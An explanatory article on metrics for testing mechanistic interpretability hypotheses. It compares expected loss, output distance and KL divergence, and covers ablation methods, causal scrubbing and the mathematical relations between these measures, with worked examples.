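# Expected loss and output distance as metrics for testing mechanistic interpretability hypotheses

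## How a hypothesis about a network is tested, and what the test measures

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. To test a hypothesis about those computations, researchers disturb everything in the network that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, run the network again and measure the change. They can compare the network's average error on a dataset before and after the disturbance (expected loss), or compare its outputs on each input (output distance). The two metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis, and researchers disagree over which one to rely on.

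*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes one of the field's two main approaches as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test those hypotheses. Expected loss and output distance are both used in the testing step. When a hypothesis fails, researchers revise either how they divided the network or their account of the parts. If a wrong hypothesis scores well on the metric, they lose that reason to revise.

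### Networks, circuits and hypotheses

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps. These steps use weights, which are fixed by training, and activations, which the network computes for each input. A computational graph represents the steps, with a node for each computation and an edge wherever one computation uses the result of another.

The researcher chooses how finely the graph divides the network. For transformers, the architecture of current language models, the usual nodes are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and MLP layers, which work on each position separately. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to search for circuits, uses this division and treats it as a modelling choice. The division is convenient because every head and MLP layer adds its result to a running total, the residual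 stream. The input to a later component is therefore a sum with one term from each earlier component, and a researcher can change one term without changing the others.

A circuit is a subgraph, a set of nodes and edges that someone claims is enough to produce a particular behaviour. The standard example uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for it that consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as a reference.

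A list of 26 heads does not specify what the heads compute. *Causal Scrubbing*, a testing method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in December 2022, requires a fuller hypothesis with three parts. G is the computational graph of the network. I, the interpretation, is a graph, usually much smaller, whose nodes are steps a person can understand, such as "is the first number greater than 3?". The correspondence c pairs each node of I with a node of G, and wherever I has an edge, G must have one between the paired nodes. Leaving a node of G unpaired amounts to claiming that it does not matter for the behaviour.

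### Three kinds of ablation

Researchers test the hypothesis that a component does not matter by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with a value that should carry no relevant information and letting the rest of the network run. They test a circuit by ablating everything outside it.

Zero ablation sets the component's activation to 0. It is easy to do, but 0 may be far from any value the component outputs, in which case the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training.

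Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit this way. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they computed a separate mean for each token position (a token is a word or piece of a word) over prompts that had three different names instead of a repeated one, with about seven prompts per sentence template. The mean contains no information about the current input, but it too can be a value that no real input produces.

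Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it produces on another, randomly drawn input. The activation keeps its usual range and variation and loses only its dependence on the current input. Redwood Research preferred this kind of ablation because the hypothesis being tested is normally about what information the network uses. The network may need a typical output from the component without needing one specific to the current input.

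The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical network in which the type of ablation affects whether a module appears important. The network normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but because training randomly switched parts off, it learned to use M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zero ablation of M2 triggers this fallback, so performance holds up and M2 appears unimportant. Resampling gives M2 a wrong output instead of a zero one, so the fallback isn't triggered and performance drops.

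Researchers also choose between ablating nodes and ablating edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) defines circuits as sets of edges, and the edges into an attention head's query, key and value inputs can be ablated separately. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them.

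### Causal scrubbing on a small graph

Ordinary ablation can test the claim that a component is irrelevant, but not a claim about what a relevant component computes. Causal scrubbing extends resampling to test claims about computation. Redwood Research explains the method with a toy network that takes three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, where each input has a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C take the numbers as input, node D takes the outputs of A, B and C, and a last node computes the loss by comparing D's output with the label.

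The hypothesis is that A computes whether z1 is greater than 3, B computes whether z2 is greater than 3, D computes whether at least one of these is true, and C and z3 are irrelevant. If so, two kinds of replacement should be harmless. A's activations on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable, because z1 is greater than 3 in both. C's activation can be replaced with its activation on any other input.

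Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once, working backwards from the output. One run goes like this (the numbers after the second step are invented for illustration):

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". The loss at the end will use this label.
2. D's value under the hypothesis is "true" here. Draw another input at random from all those with the same value for D, say (8, 0, 4).
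3. On (8, 0, 4), A's condition is true and B's is false. For A, draw any input with z1 above 3, say (9, 1, 2). For B, draw any input with z2 at 3 or below, say (2, 3, 8). For C, draw any input at all.
4. A should depend only on z1, so keep the 9 and take z2 and z3 from yet another random input. Likewise keep the 3 for B and take z1 and z3 from elsewhere.
5. Run A, B and C on these patched-together inputs, run D on the results, and compute the loss against the label from the first step.

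None of the numbers reaching D now comes from the reference input. If the hypothesis is right, D should still give the output it gives on inputs where at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3. The network with these swaps is called the scrubbed model. The researcher repeats the run for many reference inputs and averages the losses to get the scrubbed model's expected loss, E_scrubbed.

Redwood Research's convention is to use the same random draw for all the irrelevant inputs to a single node, and different draws for different nodes. Without this convention, the result would depend on whether the researcher had represented an attention layer as one node or as one node per head.

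A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so its test is harder to pass. In Redwood Research's study of a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, testing the most detailed hypothesis mixed up to 51 different inputs in a single run. The test checks whether inputs are interchangeable in the network where the hypothesis groups them together, but not whether the hypothesis is right about which activation value stands for "true".

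The loss enters this procedure only as the final node of the graph. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that the algorithm does not distinguish the model's part of the graph from the metric's part. A researcher can therefore make the same swaps and score the result with a different metric.

### Metrics that compare losses

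Write f(x) for the original model's loss on input x. For a language model this is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. With E for an average over the dataset, the metric that Redwood Research proposed is the loss gap:

loss gap = | E[f(x)] − E_scrubbed |

A gap of 0.2 may be large for one model and trivial for another, so researchers usually rescale it into a percentage, the loss recovered:

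loss recovered = (E_scrubbed − E_randomized) / (E_model − E_randomized) × 100%

E_model equals E[f(x)]. E_randomized is the baseline loss, measured after shuffling the correct labels among the model's outputs. A score of 100% therefore means the loss equals the original model's, and 0% means it equals that of a model whose outputs are unrelated to its inputs. Scores can also be above 100% or below 0%.

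The percentage of loss recovered depends strongly on the baseline. Redwood Research's parenthesis checker had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the labels raised it to 4.30, which served as the baseline. The most detailed hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 1.22, so it recovered 72% of the loss. A program that reports the base rate for every input (26% of the strings are balanced) has a loss of 0.573 and recovers 87% by the same formula.

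Shuffled labels are a lenient zero point because the model stays as confident as before while many of its answers become wrong. Redwood Research chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. It regarded the percentage as a way to compare hypotheses, with little meaning as a fraction. Studies of sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations in a simpler form, often use the loss after zero ablation as the zero point instead.

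Because the loss gap averages first and subtracts afterwards, a gain on one input can pay for a harm on another. A commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a forum post that tries the method on small graphs with known answers, suggested reversing the order:

per-input loss difference = E[ | f(x) − f_scrubbed(x) | ]

Here f_scrubbed(x) is the scrubbed model's loss on reference input x for one draw of the swaps. All three metrics require the correct labels.

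### Metrics that compare outputs

A reader of Redwood Research's appendix proposed leaving the labels out and measuring how far each output had moved from the original model's output on the same input. The reader called this output distance. Write M(x) for the original model's output and S(x) for the disturbed model's. When the output is a number or a list of numbers, the obvious choice is the squared distance:

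output distance (squared) = E[ ‖M(x) − S(x)‖² ]

A language model's output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the usual measure there is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(t) is the original model's probability for token t after the text x, and q(t) is the disturbed model's, then

output distance (KL) = E[ Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) ) ]

with the sum running over all tokens. The result is zero only when the two distributions match on every input, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The weights p(t) come from the original model, so a disturbance costs most where it takes probability away from tokens that the original model favoured.

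Output distance can be a stricter test than the hypothesis was meant to face. In the toy network, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are interchangeable with respect to D, but if the network's confidence in its answer is higher on one than on the other, swapping them produces a positive distance.

Papers summarise the KL divergence differently. *MechRL* scores a circuit as 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every edge, so a perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* computes the divergence for each input and reports the maximum and the high percentiles. Zhang and colleagues use a coarser measure, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the original model pick the same answer from a fixed set of candidates. They need labels only to report this share separately for inputs the model gets right and wrong.

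The logit difference takes something from both families. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of the right token minus the score of a wrong one that the researcher has picked, "Mary" minus "John" in the example above. Researchers average it over the dataset and rescale it much as they rescale loss. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) has the formula in this form, with m for the average difference:

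logit difference recovered = (m_circuit − m_ablated) / (m_full − m_ablated)

A score of 100% means that the circuit favours the right token over the wrong one by the same average margin as the full model. A higher score means a larger margin, and a negative score means, in the usual setup, that the circuit prefers the wrong token. Computing the metric requires labels and a chosen wrong token for each input, and the logits of all other tokens don't affect it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares groups of tokens instead of single tokens. For a verb agreement task, it takes the sum of the logits of all the singular verbs and subtracts the sum for the plural ones.

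Each of these scores is called faithfulness in at least one paper, so a faithfulness of 95% can be interpreted only if the metric and the kind of ablation are known.

### Doing as well, or doing the same

A model's outputs can change while its expected loss stays the same, so expected loss and output distance can give different results. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens on two equally likely inputs. It gives the right token a probability of 0.9 on the first input and 0.6 on the second. After a disturbance, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9.

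| Metric | What it needs | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gap | Labels | 0 |
| Loss recovered | Labels and a baseline | 100% |
| Per-input loss difference | Labels | 0.41 nats |
| Output distance (squared, on the probabilities) | The original model's outputs | 0.18 |
| Output distance (KL) | The original model's outputs | 0.27 nats |
| Logit difference recovered | Labels, a chosen wrong token and a baseline | 100% |

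The disturbed model performs exactly as well as the original, but its outputs differ on both inputs. A hypothesis that permits this disturbance may be enough to explain why the model performs as well as it does, but it gives a wrong account of why the model was surer of the first answer than of the second. Redwood Research aimed to explain performance when it published causal scrubbing, mainly so that an explanation would not have to account for noise in the model's outputs.

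## What a match in loss or in outputs implies mathematically

The two metrics can differ, as they did in the two-token example, by an amount that depends on the loss function. For squared error and log loss, a short derivation shows how much. Let m and s be the outputs of the original and disturbed models on the same input, and let y be the correct label. The loss gap is signed, and a positive gap means that the disturbance made the loss worse.

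### Squared error

The disturbed model's error, s − y, is the sum of the change in output, s − m, and the original model's error, m − y. Squaring the sum, averaging over the dataset and moving the original model's loss to the left gives

E[(s − y)²] − E[(m − y)²] = E[(s − m)²] + 2E[(s − m)(m − y)]

Under squared error, the loss gap, E[(s − y)²] − E[(m − y)²], equals the output distance, E[(s − m)²], plus a cross term, 2E[(s − m)(m − y)], where m is the original model's output, s is the disturbed model's output and y is the label. The cross term is positive when the disturbance, on average, pushes outputs further in the direction of the original model's errors, and negative when it pushes them back towards the labels.

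In the two-token example, the output distance is 0.18 and the cross term is −0.18, so they cancel exactly. The disturbance changed the correct token's probability by 0.3 on both inputs. On the first input, it moved the probability away from the label, starting from an error of 0.1. On the second, it moved the probability towards the label, starting from an error of 0.4. The cross term is negative because the larger error has more weight.

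The cross term vanishes if the changes in output are unrelated to the original model's errors. One case where they must be is a model that already predicts as well as anyone could. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of how to interpret predicted probabilities, write p*(x) for the average label given the input x. For any predictor p, the expected squared loss then splits into two parts:

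E[(y − p)²] = E[(p − p*)²] + E[(y − p*)²]

The last term is randomness in the labels, which no predictor can remove. If the original model were p*, the loss gap of any disturbance made without using the labels would equal its output distance, so every change in the outputs would increase the expected loss.

If the original model's output contains random noise, independent of everything else, and the disturbance deletes it, the cross term is minus twice the output distance, so the loss falls by the output distance. A disturbance that adds the same amount of independent noise raises the loss by that amount. Redwood Research's loss gap is the absolute value of the change in loss, so it gives both disturbances the same score.

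Taking square roots yields bounds that hold whatever the cross term does. Let e_m and e_s be the root-mean-square errors of the original and disturbed models, and d the root-mean-square distance between their outputs. Root-mean-square size obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary length does, so

| e_s − e_m | ≤ d ≤ e_s + e_m

By the left inequality, models with close outputs have close errors. By the right inequality, close errors guarantee close outputs only when both models are accurate. If their errors are 0.01 and 0.05, their outputs must be between 0.04 and 0.06 apart, and the two metrics amount to the same test. If both errors are 0.5, the outputs can be anywhere from 0 to 1 apart. For example, if the label is 1, an original output of 0.5 and a disturbed output of 1.5 both have an error of 0.5 but are 1 apart.

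The metrics converge as both errors approach zero. On data with random labels, the errors cannot approach zero, so the upper bound stays loose however good the model is.

### Log loss

For a language model, p(t) and q(t) are again the probabilities that the original and disturbed models give to token t after some text. Add π(t), the frequency with which t really follows that text. The loss gap is then

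loss gap = E[ Σ π(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) ) ]

The KL divergence averages the same log ratio with p(t) in place of π(t), so it weights each token by how often the original model expects it and not by how often it occurs. Subtracting one from the other gives

loss gap = KL + E[ Σ (π(t) − p(t)) · log( p(t) / q(t) ) ]

which has the same form as the squared-error identity: a distance plus a cross term that pairs the original model's errors with the change the disturbance made.

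A zero loss gap puts no limit on the output distance. For example, an input may have two possible labels, each correct half the time. If the original model gives the first label a probability of 0.8 and the disturbed model gives it 0.2, each is overconfident by the same amount in opposite directions. Both then have a loss of 0.916 nats, so the loss gap is zero, but the KL divergence between their outputs is 0.832 nats. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001 instead, the divergence rises to 6.9 nats and the gap is still zero.

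The reverse failure involves rare labels. Suppose the original model gives some label a probability of 0.001 and the disturbed model gives it one in a billion, with the rest of the probability on a single alternative. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, because the large log ratio for the rare label has a weight of 0.001. When that label is correct, the loss rises by 13.8 nats. If it is correct once in a thousand times, matching the original model's probability, the average rise is also 0.013. If it is correct once in a hundred times, the average rise is 0.137, more than ten times the divergence. Making the original probability smaller and the disturbed one smaller still can keep the divergence near zero while the loss on that label grows without limit.

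For log loss, then, neither quantity bounds the other, because the triangle inequality used for squared error fails for KL divergence. Two weaker guarantees hold under added assumptions, and both rely on Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of tokens.

One guarantee applies when the original model never badly underrates a label. If no label is more than K times as frequent as the original model expects, then

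| loss gap | ≤ K · ( KL + √(2·KL) )

With K = 2 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the loss can change by at most 0.30 nats. The bound is loose because of the square root, and a divergence that looks negligible can still allow a noticeable change in loss.

The other guarantee is that two models with near-minimal loss have similar outputs. A model's expected log loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by the KL divergence from the true frequencies to the model. If the original and disturbed models are both within 0.005 nats of that minimum, each is within 0.05 of the true frequencies in total variation, so they are within 0.1 of each other. The squared-error result for accurate models is similar, but it requires losses close to zero rather than close to the minimum. Even here, the KL divergence between the two models has no upper bound, because the disturbed model can assign almost no probability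 to a token that the original model gives a probability of one in a thousand.

### What calibration contributes

The log-loss cross term is zero when π = p on every input, meaning that the original model's probabilities are the true frequencies. This condition is stricter than perfect calibration in the usual sense. Gopalan and Hu define a predictor as perfectly calibrated if, among all the inputs to which it gives a probability v, the event occurs with frequency v. For example, it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) warns that people easily confuse calibration with the stricter condition, which is much harder to achieve.

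The two conditions differ enough that the metrics can give different results. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input, A and B. The event occurs on 90% of A inputs and 10% of B inputs, and the original model always gives it a probability of 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated because the event occurs half the time overall.

If a disturbance leads the model to output 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the loss falls by 0.368 nats. If it instead leads the model to output 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, the loss rises by 1.390 nats. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.511 nats in both cases. Output distance measures how far the outputs moved, not whether they moved towards the truth, even when the original model is calibrated.

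The cross term is zero if both of its parts are zero. One part involves log p, which depends only on the original model's output, and calibration makes that part zero. The other involves log q, and it is zero only if the original model's errors are uncorrelated with the disturbed model's log probabilities. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) makes the same division in a more general setting. It gives two conditions that together make a loss computed under a predictor's own probabilities match the loss under real outcomes. Calibration implies one of them, and the other, called multiaccuracy, requires the predictor's errors to average out when weighted by any function in a chosen class.

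In the example above, the disturbed model separates A from B and the original model's errors differ between them, so multiaccuracy fails. Multicalibration is a stronger property that requires calibration within each of many subgroups. If the original model is calibrated within every group of inputs that the disturbed model treats differently from the others, the loss gap equals the KL divergence.

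A trained language model meets none of these conditions exactly. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, consider the assumption that a model's predictions are close to the true next-token distribution, which would make minimising one metric amount to minimising the other, but judge that it may be unreasonable in practice. Larger models have a cross-entropy more than 1 nat below that of a model like GPT-2, so GPT-2's predictions must be at least that far from the true distribution in KL divergence. Li and Janson suggest that a larger model's probabilities would be a better stand-in for the truth, but no larger model is available to someone studying the largest one.

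### Loss compared input by input

The per-input loss difference is never smaller than the loss gap:

| E[f_scrubbed(x) − f(x)] | ≤ E[ | f_scrubbed(x) − f(x) | ]

The size of the loss gap equals the mean absolute per-input difference when the loss changes in the same direction on every input, and is smaller when the loss rises on some inputs and falls on others. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss rises by 1.386 nats when one label is correct and falls by 1.386 nats when the other is. These changes cancel on average, so the loss gap is 0 even though the mean absolute per-input difference is 1.386 nats.

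For squared error, output distance limits this stricter quantity too. The change in loss on one input factors into (s − m)(s + m − 2y), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

loss gap ≤ per-input loss difference ≤ d · (e_m + e_s)

where the loss gap is again an absolute value. If two models have errors of 0.5 and outputs 0.1 apart, in root-mean-square terms, their per-input losses differ by at most 0.1 on average. For log loss, the earlier bound with the factor K covers the per-input difference as well as the gap, and without an assumption of that kind there is no bound.

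Outputs can differ even when the per-input loss difference is zero. Under squared error, outputs equally far from the label on opposite sides have the same loss. Log loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the first is correct, and a disturbance swaps the other two probabilities, the loss on that input is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.896 nats and the most likely wrong token is different. With only two possible labels, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so equal log loss on an input implies equal output probabilities.

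### A loss with the original model's outputs as labels

Nothing in the formula for a loss requires y to be the correct answer. Li and Janson use the name "ablation loss gap" for the following quantity, where L is a loss function, M the full model and M_A the same model with component A ablated:

ablation loss gap = E[ L(M_A(x), M(x)) ] − E[ L(M(x), M(x)) ]

The ablation loss gap uses the full model's prediction in place of the label and subtracts the full model's loss against its own prediction. With squared error, the subtracted term is zero, so the gap is E[(s − m)²], the output distance. With cross-entropy against the full model's whole predicted distribution, the subtracted term is the entropy of that distribution, so the gap is the KL divergence. The ablation loss gap is therefore an output distance in the terms used here. Whether a "loss" reported in a paper is an expected loss or an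 output distance depends on whether it was computed against the labels or the full model's predictions.

Using only the original model's top token as the label gives the average of log(p/q) for that token. This average can be negative and ignores every other token, so it is closer to an ordinary loss gap than to a distance.

A search that scores subsets of a model's components by their loss against the model's own outputs cannot find one that beats the full model, because no ablated copy can predict those outputs better than the model itself. The ablation loss gap is therefore never below zero, and it is zero for the full model. With true labels, the gap can be negative. Li and Janson point out that a model may sacrifice some performance on a narrow task to do better on other text, so a subset of its components can outperform the full model on that task.

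*Circuit Condensation* contains a mild example of this. On its verb agreement task, the median circuit has an accuracy of 0.777, against 0.764 for the original model. This is the only one of the paper's four tasks where the circuits are more accurate than the original. It also has the largest median KL divergence of the four, 0.254 nats, measured from the circuit to the full model after the method's extra training.

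Output distance also needs less data to estimate than expected loss does. For each text, a dataset contains one next token, a single draw from π, while the model gives a probability for every token. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each labelled input contributes a loss change of +1.386 or −1.386. An average over 100 of them has a standard error of 0.14 around the true gap of zero, whereas the KL divergence can be computed exactly from one input. Li and Janson treat this efficiency as a major advantage, and it would help even a researcher who cared mainly about the loss, if the model were close enough to the true distribution.

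KL divergence can also depend heavily on the kind of ablation. Li and Janson imagine a classifier that has two inputs, assigns a different label to each with complete confidence, and relies entirely on component A to tell them apart. If ablation only removes the information A carries, a sensible model assigns each label a probability of 0.5, and the divergence is 0.693 nats. If ablation inserts A's activation from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. Li and Janson call this additional harm "spoofing". To reduce it, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that minimises the ablation loss gap. For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John, the gap under optimal ablation was 17.7% of the gap under resampling and 11.1% of the gap under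 zero ablation. On their account, most of the output distance measured with those two methods therefore comes from misleading activations rather than missing information.

### Agreement rates

Many tests compare only answers, as Zhang and colleagues do when they count how often a circuit and the original model agree. This agreement rate is stricter than comparing accuracies, because a model can lose ten right answers and gain ten others without changing its accuracy. But it ignores how confident the model is. If a model chooses between two answers and its probability for the preferred one rises from 0.51 to 0.99, the answers agree, although the KL divergence is 1.57 nats. If that probability falls to 0.49 instead, the answers disagree, although the divergence is only 0.0008 nats.

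Let g be the gap in probability between the original model's top answer and the runner-up on a given input. By Pinsker's inequality, a perturbation can change the top answer only if it produces a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats on that input. If g is at least 0.5 on every input in a dataset and the KL divergence averages 0.01 nats, the top answer can change on at most 8% of inputs.

The table lists the metrics roughly from coarse to fine, but they cannot all be ranked this way, because full agreement neither implies a zero loss gap nor follows from one.

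| Perfect score | What it guarantees | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The same number of right answers | Which inputs the model gets right |
| Zero loss gap | The same average loss | Gains and harms that offset each other |
| Full agreement | The same answer on every input | Confidence, and so the loss |
| Zero per-input loss difference (log loss) | The same probability for the right label on every input | The probabilities of the wrong labels |
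| Zero output distance | The same output on every input | How the network computes it |

Researchers often keep only the inputs that the original model answers correctly. On those inputs the model's answer and the label are the same, so the disturbed model's accuracy is also the rate at which its answers agree with the original model's.

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a simple causal model describes a network. The researcher pairs each variable of the simple model with a part of the network. An interchange intervention runs the network on a "source" input, copies the activation of one of these parts, and pastes it into a run on a "base" input. The researcher then makes the same swap in the simple model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same answer.

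Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate this with a task on four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. The simple model has one variable for whether the first pair is equal, another for the second pair, and an output that compares them. Take pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square as the base input. The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "false". Take square, pentagon, triangle, triangle as the source, for which the answer is also "false". Copying the second-pair variable from source to base leaves both pairs marked as equal, so the simple model's answer becomes "true". The network passes if pasting in the corresponding neurons has the same effect. The score is the average over interventions:

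interchange intervention accuracy = E[ 1(network's answer after the swap = simple model's answer after the swap) ]

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

In causal scrubbing, every swap should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is true. An interchange intervention may be expected to change the answer, so its result is compared with the simple model's prediction, whereas output distance compares with the original network's undisturbed output. A component that does nothing would pass any number of swaps that should have no effect, but it would fail the interchange intervention in the example. Geiger and colleagues note that if the source and the base are the same input, interchange intervention accuracy reduces to ordinary input–output accuracy.

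Interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs as coarsely as any agreement rate, since it considers only the top answer. Geiger and colleagues place it in a general scheme in which the researcher chooses a similarity function for the outputs, a probability distribution over the interventions and a statistic that summarises the results. This metric uses exact equality and the mean. Replacing equality with KL divergence gives a finer score over the same interventions, and replacing the mean with the maximum gives a worst-case score. The signed change in loss also fits the scheme if the labels are part of the model and the statistic is the absolute value of the mean. The loss gap misses offsetting errors because it combines a signed comparison with a mean, and changing either one fixes this.

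When a metric averages agreement across inputs, gains on some inputs can't cancel harms on others, but the average can still hide where a hypothesis fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute (o1 and o2) or o3 from three true-or-false conditions, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They tested whether an activation in layer 7 encodes the final answer and measured an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78. They then grouped inputs whose activations could be swapped successfully, and found that the hypothesis held almost perfectly within two groups but failed between them. The 0.78 averaged these two results. In one group "o1 and o2" was always false, so the answer always equaled o3, and an activation that carried only o3 could not be distinguished from one that carried the full answer.

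A hypothesis can score 100% on interchange intervention accuracy and still be wrong about the network's intermediate variables, because the metric checks only the output variables (Méloux, Pimentel et al., 2026, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*). Matching outputs on ordinary inputs is weaker evidence still, because different mechanisms can produce identical outputs, a problem known as equifinality. A lower mean squared error or KL divergence doesn't resolve this without interventions on the network's parts. Méloux and colleagues propose a metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, that can score intermediate variables together with the output. It also intervenes on the parts of the system that the hypothesis leaves out, to check that they have no influence.

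## The argument for explaining the loss, and the replies to it

Redwood Research compared average losses because the behaviour a researcher wants to explain is often an average. Causal scrubbing applies to any behaviour that a researcher can write as the expectation of some function over a dataset. The appendix gives the example of Nanda and Lieberum's analysis of a model that does modular addition, which explains why the model has a low loss on validation data, the examples held back from training. Another example in the appendix doesn't involve loss. Cammarata and colleagues explained why the activation of certain neurons in an image model correlates with the orientation of a curve in the picture. In both cases the researchers explain one number computed over many inputs, which they can do without explaining every output.

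The reader who proposed output distance argued that an unchanged loss can hide large changes in the outputs. Redwood Research agreed, and conceded that a test on outputs would let fewer wrong hypotheses through, but it kept the loss for two reasons. First, the loss measures how well the model does its task, whereas people rarely care about the KL divergence or squared distance from the old outputs. Second, and more importantly, a hypothesis that must reproduce every output also has to account for noise.

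The comments on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* contain a fuller version of this argument from the point of view of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. A commenter who defended the loss might want to know why a model does well on validation data, to help predict whether it will also do well on a particular new kind of data. The commenter argued that if part of the model's output is random interference, understanding that part won't improve the prediction, so a hypothesis shouldn't score worse for leaving it out.

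Redwood Research gives the extreme case of an untrained network with random weights. Suppose its outputs have variance σ² over the dataset and are unrelated to the labels. The natural hypothesis is that the output carries no information about the label, so causal scrubbing swaps the whole input for another one. Under squared error, the expected loss does not change, so the loss gap is zero. The output distance is 2σ², the average squared difference between the outputs on two unrelated inputs. To reduce it to zero, the researcher would have to treat every weight as relevant, although the network does "nothing interesting". Loss recovered is undefined here because the model's loss equals the shuffled-label baseline, so the formula divides by zero.

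The random network's weights still fully determine its output on each input. Calling that output noise means only that it doesn't help predict the label.

### Two variables in one neuron

Trained networks can contain a milder form of the same thing. A network with more variables to track than neurons may store two variables in one neuron, where each distorts the other. The appendix analyses the smallest case, a single neuron and two independent variables, x1 and x2, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Training can make the neuron store both variables if they are about equally important and usually zero.

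For example, suppose the target is x1² + x2² and the model outputs (x1 + x2)², which equals x1² + x2² + 2·x1·x2. Let each variable independently be 0 on 99% of inputs and +10 or −10 on the rest. The interference term, 2·x1·x2, is nonzero only when both variables are, which happens on one input in 10,000, and it then makes the output wrong by 200. The expected squared loss is therefore 200²/10,000 = 4. A model that ignored x2 would have a loss of 100, so sharing the neuron is much better.

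Redwood Research explains such a model by rewriting its output as a sum of this kind. The hypothesis is that the single-variable terms account for the performance and the interference term is unimportant, so causal scrubbing replaces the interference term with its value on another random input. Errors of 200 now occur on different inputs, but just as often. The loss is therefore still 4 and the hypothesis passes, although the output distance is 8.

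The same pattern holds for any target t and output t + e, where e has mean zero and variance v and is unrelated to t.

| Treatment of e | Squared loss | Change in loss | Output distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | v | 0 | 0 |
| Resample it | v | 0 | 2v |
| Split it in half and resample each half separately | v/2 | −v/2 | 1.5v |
| Delete it | 0 | −v | v |

The loss gap is zero when the noise is resampled and has size v when it is deleted, even though deletion leaves a model that makes no mistakes. Output distance instead ranks deletion as better than resampling, because deletion gives a distance of v, the minimum for any replacement that lacks information about e. Output distance therefore favours replacing whatever a hypothesis leaves out with its average, but still penalizes the omission.

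The third row comes from a warning in the appendix. If a researcher writes 2·x1·x2 as x1·x2 + x1·x2 and resamples the two halves separately, the result averages two draws of the noise, and that average varies less than a single draw. The scrubbed model then has a loss of 2, while the real one has a loss of 4. The hypothesis could also contain an error that raises the loss by 2, and the gap would be zero.

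Resampling does reveal noise that another part of the network corrects. If a later component subtracts half of e, the original loss is v/4. Resampling e and the correction separately gives v + v/4, five times the original loss, and the hypothesis fails. Redwood Research says that its strategy works as long as the error is unstructured, and that if the model compensates for the error, the hypothesis has to describe how.

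A researcher who prefers output distance could subtract the part that comes from noise. Suppose the hypothesis wrongly omits a real part of the computation, g, which has variance w and is unrelated to everything else. Causal scrubbing resamples g along with e, so the output distance is 2v + 2w. The loss rises from v to v + 2w, a gap of 2w. Subtracting a noise floor of 2v from the distance also leaves 2w, so with this kind of noise the corrected distance equals the loss gap.

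The difficulty is finding v. With labels, the researcher can set v equal to the original model's loss, which assumes that all of the model's errors are noise. Without labels, the floor still has to come from something other than the hypothesis under test. The distance between two runs of the scrubbed model with different random swaps does not work as the floor. That distance is 2v + 2w, and subtracting it leaves zero however large g is, because the test resamples the omitted computation exactly as it resamples the noise.

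### Whether the leftovers matter on other data

Another commenter on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* argued that a hypothesis must not leave out noise that affects the outputs. In the commenter's view, if someone claims that a group of neurons computes one function, but it computes that function plus something else, the claim is wrong and the metric should reflect that. The commenter also argued that scoring by average loss gives researchers a lot of freedom to propose spurious hypotheses and pass off the failures as small random fluctuations.

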